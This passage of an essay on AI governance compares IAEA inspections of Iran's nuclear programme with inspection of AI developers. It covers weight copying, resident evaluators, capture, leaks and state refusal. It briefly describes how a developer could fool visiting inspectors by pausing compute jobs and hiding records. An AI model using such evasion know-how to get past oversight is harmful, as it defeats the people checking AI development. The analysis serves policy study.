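Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. Iran's deputy foreign minister, quoted by UNB, said that 493 of the 682 inspections the agency carried out in 32 states were in Iran. Inspectors entered the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on June 10, three days before Israel began bombing. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, an increase of 32.3 kg in four weeks. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, that is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

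This knowledge was detailed but incomplete. Inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made, and on June 12 the agency's board found that it couldn't rule out diversion of nuclear material. Inspectors could measure the stockpile each month, but this didn't stop it from growing, and other governments had to decide what to do about it.

Israel's strikes, which the United States later joined, lasted from June 13 to 24. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 13, the day after Iran announced the plant, but the strikes prevented the visit. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that nobody from the agency has ever inspected the plant or confirmed exactly where it is.

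Inspections partly resumed for a while. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to restart them, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to an IAEA statement (2025). But Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement and declared it void, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second war began in February 2026.

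By November 2026 inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power plant. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA can't locate the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), but by November it hadn't checked the material for 17 months. At a board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling," Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran now says inspectors can't return to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and the United States meets its conditions, which include lifting sanctions, according to Asharq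 Al-Awsat (2026).

Iranian officials said in 2025 that damage from the strikes had stopped enrichment, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing the bombed plants. But he was relying on satellite pictures and other outside evidence, which can show a ruined building much better than a few hundred kilograms of uranium in a tunnel. Governments now have to guess where the stockpile is, although they previously knew its size to a fraction of a kilogram.

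### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors can help prevent the training of a forbidden model, but they can't account for one afterwards as they would for uranium, because model weights can be copied. If an inspector seals a container of uranium and finds the seal intact a month later, the material is still inside and nobody else has it. An inspector who finds a file of model weights on a server can't tell from it how many copies exist elsewhere.

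Uranium enriched to 60% has few civilian uses, so a large stockpile is suspicious in itself, whereas an inspector who finds a hundred thousand busy AI chips has to establish what they are doing. A permitted job can also turn into a forbidden one without anybody moving a machine.

AI developers also work much faster than nuclear programs. Iraq's secret program ran for about a decade without producing a bomb. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training could need to notice a violation within days, and even the IAEA's one-month detection target would be too slow for a six-day run. Diplomacy is even slower. After the bombing, Iran and the agency took almost three months to agree on how inspections might resume, long enough for the 471,000-chip site to complete about 14 such runs.

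The French fuel cutoff has only a weak equivalent in AI, because chips keep working for years after the last delivery, while a reactor eventually stops without new fuel. A chip that needed a regularly renewed license would be more like the reactor, since it would stop working if the license lapsed.

Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Regular interviews could help inspectors keep track of these researchers. The inspectors' advantage would shrink as AI took over more of the research.

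### Staff inside the companies

The United States already keeps government inspectors at dangerous private sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They have offices there, can go almost anywhere without an escort, and can watch the operators at work. The commission moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't become too attached to the plant.

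The independent evaluators Amodei proposed in November 2026 would do something similar at AI laboratories. They could read the plan for a training run before it started, follow the results and ask a researcher why a safety test had disappeared. In October 2026, after a three-week visit, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents that no satellite could have revealed. A permanent evaluator could also check whether the company closed such gaps and whether new ones appeared.

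All this would mainly inform the American government. A rival or a foreign regulator would learn only what Washington or the companies chose to pass on. To rely on the evaluators, it would need some of its own people among them, or a reason to believe the Americans. Exchanging evaluators with China would solve that problem, but each government would have to let the other's experts into its most valuable companies.

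Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to on-site monitoring. The IAEA put the cost of its extra monitoring under the Iran agreement at €10.4 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large AI campus.

### Capture, leaks and refusal

Inspectors stationed at a site can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over years while resident inspectors were at the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found that the agency had delayed a shutdown partly to spare the owner the expense. An AI evaluator would face similar temptations. The developer controls much of what the evaluator sees, understands the technology better and may be the evaluator's next employer. Rotating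 evaluators reduces the risk of capture by the developer, but it also loses hard-won knowledge in a field that changes every few months.

Visiting inspectors are easier to fool than resident ones because the host can prepare for them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) describes Iran giving false explanations, moving equipment and cleaning up sites. An AI developer could pause a computing job, hide its records and resume when the inspectors left. But inspectors caught many of Iran's deceptions, which suggests that visits can produce evidence even when the host tries to mislead, if the inspectors know what to ask for.

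Inspectors can leak information by accident. In May 2025 two IAEA inspectors mistakenly took pages describing the inside of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna. The agency returned the pages and said they contained nothing that endangered the plant, but Iran barred both inspectors. AI secrets are even harder to protect from a visitor, because an important training method may fit in a few sentences that the visitor can remember.

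Sometimes the leak is deliberate. In 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam's government. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Iran now says the IAEA probably wants to see the bombed sites to find out how well American weapons worked. The US government gave Iran another argument against inspections in November 2026 by offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

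A host that suspects inspectors of choosing targets may conclude that complying puts it in more danger. Suppose inspectors raise the chance of detecting a violation from 50% to 90%, but also raise the host's estimate of its chance of being attacked despite complying from 10% to 30%. Suppose also that a detected violation has a 50% chance of being punished, and that the host loses 100 if it is punished or attacked. The threat then outweighs gains from violating of up to (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1) × 100 = 15 without the inspectors and (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3) × 100 = 15 with them, so better detection gives the outsider no extra leverage.

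A host state can also refuse to admit inspectors. Barnett expects states to be especially reluctant to open military data centers and classified research programs, where a forbidden project would be easiest to hide. A weak state may give way under sanctions, as Iraq did in 1991, though Iran has held out through sanctions and two wars. The United States and China can refuse at much less risk, and they host most of the sites inspectors would want to see.
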